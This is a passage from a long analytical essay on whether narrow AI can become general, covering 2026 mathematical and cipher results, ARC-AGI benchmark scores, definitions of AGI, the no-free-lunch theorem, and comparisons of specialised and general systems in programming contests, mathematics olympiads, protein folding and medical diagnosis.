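According to the Jacobian conjecture, if a map uses polynomials to send each point of a space to another point, and its Jacobian determinant (a measure of local stretching) is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo it. By July 2026 a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. Compounding errors matter much less when wrong attempts can be ruled out quickly, but quick verification doesn't explain how the model came up with the right one.

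The historical ciphers are closer to ordinary question answering. AFP reported in *‘Mixed feelings’* in October 2026 that people using general-purpose models had solved dozens of them that fall. Nobody had solved these ciphers before, so the solutions could not have been in the models' training text. An engineer named Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that AI had helped crack most of the list since mid-September.

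Later results went further. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down in a finite time. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

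This seems to refute Goertzel's prediction about PhD-level reasoning. One could argue that the new systems are not variations on the transformer, because Goertzel's definition excludes models with radically new elements and outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's internal models to check for them. But that defence would remove most of the prediction's interest, since these systems plainly came from improving language models step by step.

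The closed-scope account is less exact than the prediction, because "bounded by the training text" can mean several things. If it means that models can only give answers somebody has already written down, the account is false. If it means that they can only use published methods, the results count somewhat against it, but one can usually describe a new proof, like most human proofs, as a combination of old methods. If it means that they can only do familiar kinds of task, the results are consistent with it, because proving theorems and breaking ciphers are very old activities with many examples on the Internet.

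Roitblat could reply similarly. Mathematical problems are well structured, meaning that there is a definite way to tell whether one has solved them. Protecting Venice from floods is not a well-structured problem, because someone has to decide whether to build barriers, raise the city or reduce carbon emissions, and even afterwards it may be unclear whether the choice was right. Roitblat thinks a general intelligence would have to cope with such problems from the beginning, including deciding what the problem is, and success with conjectures and ciphers is little evidence that a system can do this.

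### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test models on tasks that resemble nothing in their training. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule, such as filling in every closed shape, turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Solvers need only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count.

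People find the tasks fairly easy. Two people who tried the private tasks of the original version scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Each task in the harder second version was solved by at least two members of the public without training. But between two and ten people attempted each one, so a typical person might not solve them all.

The third version, which appeared in March 2026, consists of small games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a set of permitted actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions a system needs on each level with the number people needed when they first played the game. This is close to Chollet's definition because it measures how much experience of the game the system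 needs, though it doesn't account for the experience the system had before playing.

The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July, when OpenAI's leading model was GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, or 99.9% with a more helpful setup. In that setup, it used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person in a comparison group drawn from about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

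The table gives results for three leading models, from ARC Prize's *Results* and, in the last column, from Faisal.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, best setup | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

The setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other setup, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol used the standard setup. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% in the standard setup and Sol's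 7.8%, which is still a very large difference.

Voss might call the adapter external intelligence, since people designed it. But it contains nothing about any particular game, and human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The objection applies more strongly to the software that Zeng and colleagues built. It doesn't tell a model how any game works, but it makes the model find out by writing the game's rules as a program and checking the program against what has happened. The model then uses the program to plan. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13% to 95%.

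Goertzel's test for narrowness is to change the task and see whether a person has to rework the system. These results are impressive by that standard, because the games changed and nobody rewrote anything between them. They are strong evidence that Astra can adapt within the range the games cover. But ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games are small, their rules never involve chance, and each has a definite end, unlike most of what people have to deal with.

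Some evidence also suggests that success on one version doesn't carry over to the next. Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the first version and 81.7% on the second but only 2.6% on the third. The difference in setups can't explain most of this drop, since the leading models scored at least 49.8% even in the standard setup. A model with just 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, got 35.7% on the public leaderboard for the second version, and it presumably can't do much else. So a narrow system can make progress on a test of general intelligence, as Watson did on a quiz that seemed to require it.

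Language models have begun to improve at longer games too. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to get substantially better over ten playthroughs of a board game. So Voss and Jovanović's complaint that language models acquire nearly all their knowledge before anyone uses them is now less true.

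ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version of its benchmark in early 2027 that will require new ideas rather than new uses of known ones. If someone finds a way to score it, this version would test the part of Goertzel's account that the mathematical results leave open.

### The case that general intelligence has arrived

Some people think the evidence was already sufficient before any of these results. In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that current language models have general intelligence by any reasonable standard, including Turing's. In their view, a general intelligence needs a sufficient range of abilities at a sufficient level. It does not have to be perfect, master every subject or think the way people do, since no person would meet all of those conditions. Chen and colleagues think we should judge whether machines have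 general intelligence the same way we judge it in other people, from what they say and do.

This is a good argument against anyone who keeps raising the standard for machines, but it is less useful for deciding what the standard is. Goertzel and Morris disagree about how many abilities are sufficient and at what level. The argument also gives little weight to how a system acquired its abilities, which Chollet considers most important. Someone who took thirty years to learn chess can still play chess, but a system's speed of learning is a better guide than its present skill to how it will do at a game nobody has invented yet.

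Many critics of AGI claims attack the definition of intelligence behind them. *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, for example, endorses an essay by the philosopher Edward Feser for exposing a loose definition in one claim by academics. The complaint is fair, but if the stricter definition requires a mind, the dispute becomes Searle's, about whether running a program is enough for one, and no longer concerns how wide a range of tasks the models can handle.

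The claim reached a much larger audience in September 2026. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition of AGI or a test for it, and that researchers have not agreed on one. It adds that the combined abilities of several systems are not evidence about any one of them. For instance, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from a more capable internal model, and Astra only helped to check it. The unit distance and Jacobian results came from yet other models.

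Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, responded to Huang by referring to a list of ten very different tasks that he had earlier proposed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The two had agreed that a system which could do eight of them would provide strong evidence of generality. Toby Walsh, another AI researcher, is quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* as saying that ARC-AGI-3 measures "a very specific part of AGI", and that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test.

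*A Definition of AGI* (2025) tries to avoid this problem by testing many abilities separately. Its standard is a well-educated adult, and it uses a psychological theory to divide human intelligence into ten areas, such as reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. The models did well in areas that depend on knowledge but very badly at storing new long-term memories. Both models are now old, so the figures are more useful as an example of the method than as a guide to current models.

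A total of this kind depends on how one combines the areas. If a system scores 100% in nine of the ten areas and zero in memory, a simple average gives it 90%, which sounds nearly human. If a mind is only as good as its weakest essential part, the system should score zero. A person with such complete amnesia would indeed struggle to hold down most jobs.

### Whether there is one scale at all

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this problem has no solution. If one set of weights gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another that is just as plausible will give a very different number. They would presumably make the same objection to Legg and Hutter. Weighting environments by simplicity is elegant but still a choice, and a calculation that gives a two-button game so much more weight than chess does not obviously measure what most people mean by intelligence.

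One proposal is to ask how familiar the intelligence of AI systems is, rather than how intelligent they are. Human intelligence is familiar to us, and we know roughly which abilities go together in people. On this view, AI is "strange intelligence", which may combine superhuman ability with mistakes that hardly any person would make. The underlying idea comes from the philosopher Susan Schneider, who argues that machines may surpass us without ever being like us.

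An odd error is therefore weak evidence that a program lacks general intelligence. Researchers can make a program label a strawberry as a toy poodle by altering the image in a way that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which suggests that such programs respond consistently to real features of the images that human eyes miss. This counts against critics' conclusion that the programs only appear to recognise things. People make odd errors too when they fall for optical illusions, and nobody thinks this shows that they lack general intelligence.

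High test scores are also weak evidence that a language model is general. People who do well on an IQ test may have other abilities too, but a language model can outscore the average person without having those abilities, because the correlation applies only to people. Inkling 2 Small's results suggest the same is true of the ARC puzzles.

Both points are convincing when applied to single tests, which is how Chilson and Schwitzgebel state them, but they are weaker against a large body of evidence. If a model failed whenever someone changed the rules of a task, the failures would be good evidence of narrowness, even if each looked like a harmless blind spot. And a system that does well at proofs, ciphers, unfamiliar games and most office work has passed tests that have little in common, so it makes sense to consider its successes together.

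Even without a single scale, we can compare the generality of some systems. If one system can do everything another can and more, it is more general however we weight the tasks. GPT-6 Astra can do almost everything a pocket calculator can, and more. But Astra and a person can each do things the other can't, so which is more general depends on how we weight the tasks.

### What happens to the words "narrow" and "general"

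Legg and Hutter's definition scores systems as more or less intelligent, with no border between narrow and general. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, therefore describe machine intelligence as a continuum that extends past the human level. A drawback is that a system that is excellent at one thing can get the same score as one that is slightly useful at several. "Narrow" then means little more than "not very intelligent", which is a poor description of a system as good at chess as Deep Blue.

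Chollet uses "narrow" and "general" to describe how a system learns. A large collection of hand-written programs could do every existing job and still be narrow, and a system with no skills yet could be general. Anyone who calls a language model narrow or general has to say which tasks they mean and whether they are counting its pretraining.

Morris and colleagues use a much weaker definition of "general". It refers only to breadth, so a system can be general but mediocre, as ChatGPT was in 2023. By this standard, language models are general, and their history appears to be a counterexample to the claim that improving narrow systems never leads to general ones. Defenders of that claim could answer that the decisive step, training on text of every kind, was not narrow research.

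Goertzel uses "general" to mean open-ended, and he needs the term "closed-scope" because it sounds odd to call something narrow when it knows more subjects than any person. The core AGI hypothesis could still be true under that definition, but its defenders now have to name, before the next model appears, a kind of task that people can take up and language models can't. The meaning of "AGI" has already shifted since the term left the technical literature, as Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, and people could easily shift it again to suit their arguments.

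Chilson and Schwitzgebel would rather drop the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence, because every intelligence is narrow in some ways and general in others. If they are right, "Can narrow AI become general?" has no answer until somebody specifies which goals and which environments. The change from Watson to GPT-6 Astra is a very clear case of a narrow ability becoming general if the goal is answering questions in writing, but not if it is looking after a patient at home.

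## How specialised systems compare with general ones

In February 2026, Goldfeder, Wyder and two colleagues, including LeCun, argued in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that there is still good reason to build separate systems for different jobs, even though a single language model can write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions. They expect the best AI systems to be specialists, and think, for example, that different AIs should fold proteins and laundry. They also want the field to stop treating general intelligence as its goal. If they are right, narrow systems are worth building even if they never lead to general intelligence.

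### Whether people are specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues begin by arguing that human beings, the usual example of general intelligence, are not general. An educated adult can plan a journey, thread a needle and follow an argument, and people can train for a huge range of occupations, because evolution prepared us for these tasks or for ones like them. They argue that people are poor at tasks further from survival, even after a lifetime of practice. Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player in history, loses to programs that are not particularly hard to write. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by comparison with other people.

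LeCun had made the same argument on a podcast in December 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he described human brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines, meaning that with enough time, memory and data they could learn anything a computer can compute. He was also amazed that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

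Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people always have limited time, memory and attention. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they think is far from obvious, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems within those limits. They argue that we feel general because we can't perceive what we are missing.

The two sides disagree about what to compare a brain with, but hardly at all about brains themselves. If the comparison is with the set of all possible problems, nothing that could exist would be general, and the word would be useless. People do rather well on the problems anyone has a use for. Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is more relevant here than Carlsen's defeats, because nobody had trained the inventors to do it, while the programs that beat Carlsen can only play chess.

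The goal that Goldfeder and colleagues propose instead, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", is also broader than their title suggests. An AI with it could learn to outdo people at anything they can do, and could learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how quickly the AI learns. The Decoder later reported a similar view from LeCun, that real intelligence shows itself in solving new problems without prior training. The AI that Goldfeder and colleagues propose would be extremely general by Goertzel's or Chollet's standards. They recommend a learner that can become whatever specialist people need, rather than programs like Deep Blue, whose engineers did all the adapting.

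### What the no free lunch theorem assumes

The mathematical part of the case relies on the "no free lunch" theorem. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proved that any two search methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems. If a method beats random search on some problems, it must do worse on average on the rest.

For example, suppose three closed boxes stand in a row, any of them may contain a coin, and the aim is to find a coin by opening as few boxes as possible. There are seven arrangements with at least one coin. Someone who always works from left to right will open 11 boxes in total over the seven arrangements, and so will someone who uses any other order.

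Now suppose that coins always fill the row from the right, so only three of the arrangements can occur. Starting at the right finds a coin on the first attempt every time, while starting at the left takes two attempts on average. Starting at the right is worse only on the four arrangements that never occur.

The theorem therefore depends on giving every possible problem the same weight. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) shows that, for a set of equally likely problems, all methods are equally good on average if and only if shuffling the values in any problem always produces another problem in the set. The row that fills from the right fails this condition, because moving one coin from the right-hand box to the left-hand one gives an arrangement that never occurs. Very few sets of problems meet the condition, and Igel and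 Toussaint think that those of practical interest probably don't.

Wolpert and Macready later concluded, in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, that doing better than random search requires knowledge of the particular problem. That knowledge can be very broad, so the result does not necessarily favour specialised systems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) discusses a similar theorem about learning from examples. Nearly all possible sets of data are random noise, from which nothing can be learned. Real data, however, contain patterns, so a fairly short program can reproduce them. A learner that prefers simple patterns can therefore do well in many fields.

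Goldblum and colleagues found this preference in networks working far outside the field they were designed for. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged the figures as pictures, and gave them to image-recognition networks. The pictures showed nothing recognisable, but the networks still learned patterns that held for new cases.

The theorem rules out a method that is best at every conceivable problem, and Goldfeder and colleagues are right to use it against definitions of AGI that require such a method. But it doesn't show that folding proteins and folding laundry need different systems, because that depends on how much the two tasks have in common, which the theorem doesn't address.

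Their argument from limited resources has the same problem. They point out that a system dividing finite energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. But nobody needs infinitely many tasks done, and related tasks can share resources, as language tasks do after broad pretraining.

Negative transfer, in which training on one task makes a network worse at another, is better evidence for specialists. It often occurs because the tasks compete for the same parameters. It held back the Salesforce network of 2018 and, to a lesser extent, T5. Some newer models reduce this competition by using a mixture of experts, in which a small part of the network selects which other parts process each piece of text. Goldfeder and colleagues count this as specialisation inside an apparently general model. That is a fair description, but it weakens their conclusion, because someone who uses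 one such model for both proteins and laundry is using a general system, even if its parts are specialised.

They also argue that a generalist animal has traits that suit several environments but never the ideal combination for any one, and that businesses that perform too poorly disappear. But buyers often accept less than the best. Most people take photographs with their phones, even though a good camera takes better ones, because they are carrying the phone anyway.

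### Domain knowledge and domain focus

The history of AI seems at first to count against specialised systems. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, argues that general methods that take advantage of ever cheaper computing have repeatedly beaten methods based on human knowledge of a subject. Deep Blue won at chess by relying on search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Go programs succeeded once they combined search with learning from games against themselves. Statistical methods for recognising speech beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn from images replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes.

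Sutton thinks researchers keep making the mistake of building in knowledge because it always helps in the short term. Later, progress levels off, and the added knowledge makes it harder to use more computing power.

Deep Blue used a general method, search, but it could play only chess. The bitter lesson is therefore about methods, and engineers can use a general method to build a very narrow system.

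Goldfeder and colleagues rely on the difference between domain knowledge and domain focus. They accept that domain knowledge will matter less as computing grows, so the builders of a protein-folding system will need to know less about proteins. But they expect the system to keep benefiting from domain focus, which means concentrating its training and computing on proteins. AlphaZero had domain focus with little domain knowledge. DeepMind gave it no human knowledge of strategy, but the version that learned Go practised only Go.

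If Sutton is right, the advantage of domain knowledge shrinks as computing gets cheaper. The advantage of focusing on one task may not shrink, because it depends on whether a system gains more from practising that task than from learning about other things, which only direct comparisons can show.

### Programming contests

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares general and specialised systems in programming contests. Entrants write programs to solve set problems, and hidden tests check whether the programs are correct and fast enough. OpenAI started with o1, a general model trained to reason at length before answering. It built a specialised version, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students.

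The specialised version received extra training on programming and used a selection procedure that people had designed for the contest. It wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. It also wrote test inputs, and the procedure grouped programs that gave the same outputs on them. A scoring rule that OpenAI had tuned on earlier olympiads ranked the groups and chose programs to submit. The contest allowed 50 submissions per problem.

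On Codeforces, a website that holds programming contests, o1 reached a rating of 1673. The extra training raised its rating to 1807, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2214, which is better than about 98% of competitors. OpenAI's next general model, o3, reached 2724 without any procedure designed for programming.

At the 2024 olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, close to the middle of the field. It scored 362 when OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, so it had often written good programs without selecting them. On the same problems, o3 later scored 396 with the usual limit of 50, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. OpenAI simply submitted the 50 attempts on which o3 had used the most computation. During training, o3 had learned its own ways to check its work, and it often wrote a slow, simple program as well as a fast one and compared their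 answers.

These results support Sutton's view of domain knowledge. Specialisation added 541 points to o1's Codeforces rating, and 407 of them came from the selection procedure, which o3 made unnecessary. The results are less informative about domain focus. OpenAI had given o3 much more training by trial and error, which suits programming problems because a computer can check the answers. The comparison was also between models of different generations. When OpenAI specialised o1 itself to make o1-ioi, the specialist was much better than the original.

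Some of o3's improvement carried over to other work. It did considerably better than o1 at fixing bugs in real software, where OpenAI used no special strategy and a procedure for choosing contest entries would not have helped.

In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of specialisation more directly. They gave two of Nvidia's general models, Nano and Ultra, further training based on 22,000 contest problems. The table shows average single-attempt results on problems from the 2025 olympiad and the 2025 finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a contest for university teams. GLM-5.2 is a general model from another developer.

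| Model | IOI 2025, share of points | ICPC 2025, share of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nano, general | 21.7% | 16.9% |
| Nano, after contest training | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Ultra, general | 45.5% | 54.0% |
| Ultra, after contest training | 50.7% | 57.4% |
| GLM-5.2, general | 66.0% | 65.7% |

Ultra uses about 18 times as many parameters as Nano for each piece of text it processes. After contest training, Nano beat the general version of Ultra on the olympiad and nearly matched it on the ICPC problems, so specialised training can make up for a large difference in size. But contest training improved Ultra much less, since it was already good at such problems, and neither specialised version matched GLM-5.2.

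Ficek and colleagues trained the specialists, Nano and Ultra, on worked solutions from a general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When they instead used solutions from another general model, GLM-5.2, Ultra's olympiad score rose to 59.4%, still below GLM-5.2's own score.

Ficek and colleagues used this version of Ultra during the 2026 olympiad, under the same time limits and submission rules as the contestants. A procedure called GenCorrect generated up to 200 programs for each problem, submitted 10 that differed from one another, and used their scores to guide the next attempt. It repeated this for five rounds. For the contest itself, the team increased the last round to 1,000 programs and added a new way to choose among them. The system scored 535.4 points out of 600, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. The team believes that no AI system had previously beaten the top contestant on an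 olympiad's problems.

The changes made for this particular contest may not have mattered much. Five later runs with the standard procedure averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the winning score was well within the usual variation. But both versions had contest training, and Ficek and colleagues didn't test the leading closed models, so the result shows how strong a specialist can be but not that it is better than the best general model. The result also took up to 760 of Nvidia's processors, so it was not a comparison with the contestants on equal resources.

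Even so, o3 did not make every hand-designed procedure obsolete. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used one to get a gold-level score from gpt-oss-120b, a general model with downloadable weights. In their tests, single attempts by the same model earned about 244 points, below the gold threshold of 438. But these procedures contain little knowledge of particular problems. They mostly make good use of many attempts, so they could help with any task where a computer can run the answers and compare them.

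### The mathematical olympiad

In the International Mathematical Olympiad, general models overtook specialised ones within a year. In 2024 Google DeepMind's specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal languages that let a computer check every step.

The South China Morning Post reported that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with general-purpose reasoning models that worked in ordinary language. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Willison, 2025) says that each scored 35 points out of 42 and solved the same five problems. Willison describes Google's entry as a custom research model, so "general-purpose" here doesn't imply that the public could use it at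 the time. *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (Axios, 2025) reports that only Google had officially entered and had its result certified.

The specialised systems kept one advantage, which is that their proofs are easier to check. Wilkins (2025), in *AIs score top marks in mathematics*, reports concerns about how to verify the new systems' work. A small program can check a proof in a formal language, but a person has to read one written in English. Proof-checking programs are therefore still useful even if a general model finds the proofs.

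The mathematician Junehyuk Jung, a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, predicted after the 2025 olympiad that mathematicians would use AI to solve open research problems within a year. OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture ten months later, and language models have produced major results since. The evidence from mathematics so far strongly supports general models.

### Proteins and chess

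Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and its shape largely determines what it does. Scientists can read the sequence of amino acids easily, but measuring the shape may take months or years of laboratory work. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence, partly by comparing related proteins in other species. If two distant positions in the chain tend to change together across these proteins, they probably touch when the protein folds.

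Protein structure prediction suits a specialised system because the training data is so unlike ordinary text. A language model could be trained on everything biologists have written about proteins without being trained to predict the positions of thousands of atoms from a protein's sequence. AlphaFold was trained on that task, using structures that laboratories had already measured.

AlphaFold also shows the difference between domain knowledge and domain focus. The 2021 version contained parts designed for the geometry of protein chains. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, replaced some of these with a more general method of placing atoms, and extended its predictions to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Its designers built in less knowledge of proteins, but it still only predicted molecular structures.

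AlphaFold's original success shows that a focused learning system could do better than older specialised methods. It doesn't directly test the claim that specialists beat general systems, because no general model at the time was good enough at the task to be a serious rival. Goldfeder and colleagues argue from negative transfer that a system trained on both proteins and laundry would do worse. This is plausible for two such different tasks, but they don't report an experiment that tests it.

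Chess programs such as Stockfish have a different advantage, because they can examine millions of positions a second when choosing a move. A language model that wrote out its reasoning about each position would get through only a tiny fraction as many in the same time. LeCun says people are bad at chess for a similar reason, which is that our memories are too small to explore the tree of possible moves.

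But a general model that can write software could instead write a chess program or run an existing one. If Goldfeder and colleagues are right that a program that beats Carlsen isn't very difficult to write, a model that programs well enough could give itself that ability without further training. Whether the specialist or the general system then plays better chess depends on whether the program counts as part of the general system.

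### General models that use narrow tools

General models already use many narrow programs in this way. A developer gives the model a description of each tool and a format for requesting it. When the model writes a request in that format, ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model is working from. For instance, a model asked about a chess position could write the position in a chess program's notation, request an analysis, and explain the recommended move.

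The chess program can't recognise that a question is about chess or explain the answer to a beginner, and the model can't search through moves nearly as fast. Together they can do all of these things. But the model may not use the chess program when it needs to, or it may describe the position wrongly, in which case even a perfect chess program will give a useless answer. OpenAI trained o1 to write and run programs, which it could use to test its own work, so using tools well is partly a skill that general models have to learn.

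Goldfeder and colleagues also want to combine specialised systems, but they want engineers to design the coordination. When a language model chooses the tools, a general system coordinates them instead. This fits the AGI researchers' reply to Drexler that the hardest part of combining narrow systems is deciding what to use and noticing when something has gone wrong. Using a language model this way also means that a narrow program can be worth building even if no person uses it directly.

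### Medical diagnosis

Diagnosis is harder for specialised systems because almost anything about a patient might be relevant. In 2023 Google's Med-PaLM 2, a language model with extra medical training, answered 86.5% of the questions correctly on MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams. Later that year Microsoft researchers got 90.2% from GPT-4 without training it further on medicine. They showed it similar questions with worked answers, had it reason step by step, and combined its answers from several attempts. This shows that a better general model and a good procedure could outweigh the benefit of extra medical training. It doesn't show that the training was useless, because the two systems used different underlying models.

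Microsoft's newer diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, is also a specialised procedure that runs on general models. According to Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, it turns any language model into a virtual panel of doctors. At each step the panel can ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis. It also checks the cost and its own reasoning before deciding whether to go ahead. The system therefore has to choose which facts to look for, rather than being given them all at the start as in an exam question.

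In the study behind Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), an AI system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in a simulation. Generalist physicians who could use reference materials got 36% right. The physicians worked alone, and Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, points out that specialists or teams of doctors would normally handle such cases.

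The comparison with physicians provides little evidence about whether specialisation helped. Testing that requires comparing the same language model with and without the procedure. In Microsoft's earlier tests, the procedure improved every model. In the 2026 study, Microsoft tried it with models from several companies, including Google and Anthropic, and got the best results with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Syzov reports that much of the improvement came from stronger models, with the procedure adding a further benefit. Yesil (2026), in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, likewise attributes most of the improvement to the models.

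The procedure helped less with emergencies, according to Begeek's *DxO* (2026). Perhaps the usual tests settle most ordinary cases, so choosing the next test carefully helps less. Microsoft plans to compare the system's recommendations with doctors' decisions at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which should show whether it also works outside simulations.

MAI-DxO is much easier to update than Watson for Oncology, for which doctors had to enter new treatments by hand. Its medical knowledge comes mostly from the language model, so Microsoft can switch to a better model without rebuilding the rest of the system. The specialised part is useful but fairly small.

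Microsoft is still pursuing specialised models. IBTimes UK reported in November 2025 that the company was aiming for superintelligence in particular fields such as medicine rather than general-purpose AI. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* describes a plan to create a leading healthcare model with Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. A company's plans are only weak evidence that an approach works. But if the model could learn from patient records that general models weren't trained on, there would be more reason to expect an advantage than if it only received further training on published medicine.

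### What favours a specialist

Specialised systems are best suited to domains where little outside information matters. A chess position is fully described by the board and a few facts about earlier moves, so a chess program would gain nothing from knowledge of history or medicine. In McCarthy's terms, its informatic situation is bounded, which was a weakness in MYCIN but is an advantage for a program that only has to play chess. The boundary is much less clear in diagnosis, because a patient's job, holiday or new pet may explain the symptoms.

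It also helps a specialised system if the domain has its own kind of data, as protein research does, and if a computer can score the answers. Scoring is not enough by itself, since general models do very well at contest programming and mathematics, where a computer can also score the answers. The problems in both come in words, and general models can use the same scoring to practise. The reasoning they learn may also be useful in other subjects.

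Cost may be a more lasting reason to specialise than accuracy. If a company needs to sort millions of messages a day into the same six categories, a small model that does only this could be much cheaper than a large general one, though perhaps slightly less accurate. Nano's results show how much focused training can improve a small model. The argument is weaker for a task that comes up twice a year, since somebody has to collect the data, train the specialised model and keep it up to date.

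The value of a specialised system also depends on how long it stays ahead of general ones. OpenAI's version of o1 for programming contests was much better at programming than o1 itself, but the general model o3 soon overtook it. Developers of specialised systems therefore have to recover their costs before a better general model appears, or be able to move the specialised part to the new model cheaply, as Microsoft can with MAI-DxO. A chess program is less likely than most specialised systems to become obsolete, because a general model can use it as a tool.

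General models may also reduce the work needed to build specialists. In the Nvidia project, automated agents collected the contest problems and general models wrote the worked solutions, although people still chose the task and designed the training. If general models did those jobs too, they would be close to the adaptable intelligence that Goldfeder and colleagues want, and the specialists would be products of general AI.

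## Why most AI research was narrow, and whether that held the field back

For most of the field's history, researchers built specialized systems and hardly anyone worked on general AI, though general AI may soon build specialized systems itself. Narrow research may therefore have been "futile" in the third sense, that it drew people and money away from better routes to general intelligence. This claim holds only if those resources could have gone to general work and general work could have made better use of them. The first condition is largely true, but the second is much harder to establish.

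### Forecasts that failed

The founders of AI wanted to build general thinking machines and expected to succeed quickly. In 1958 Herbert Simon said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart quote this forecast in *Mind <> Computer* (1995), a special issue of the computing journal Informatica in which researchers and philosophers assessed the field.

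Simon's optimism rested on programs that solved puzzles and proved theorems in logic, but their methods broke down on larger problems. If a program has ten possible actions at each step, there are a thousand three-step plans and a trillion twelve-step plans. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion. Even a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead. Researchers usually got around this by giving a program knowledge about its particular problem, which let it ignore most of the possibilities but also made it narrow.

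### The Lighthill report

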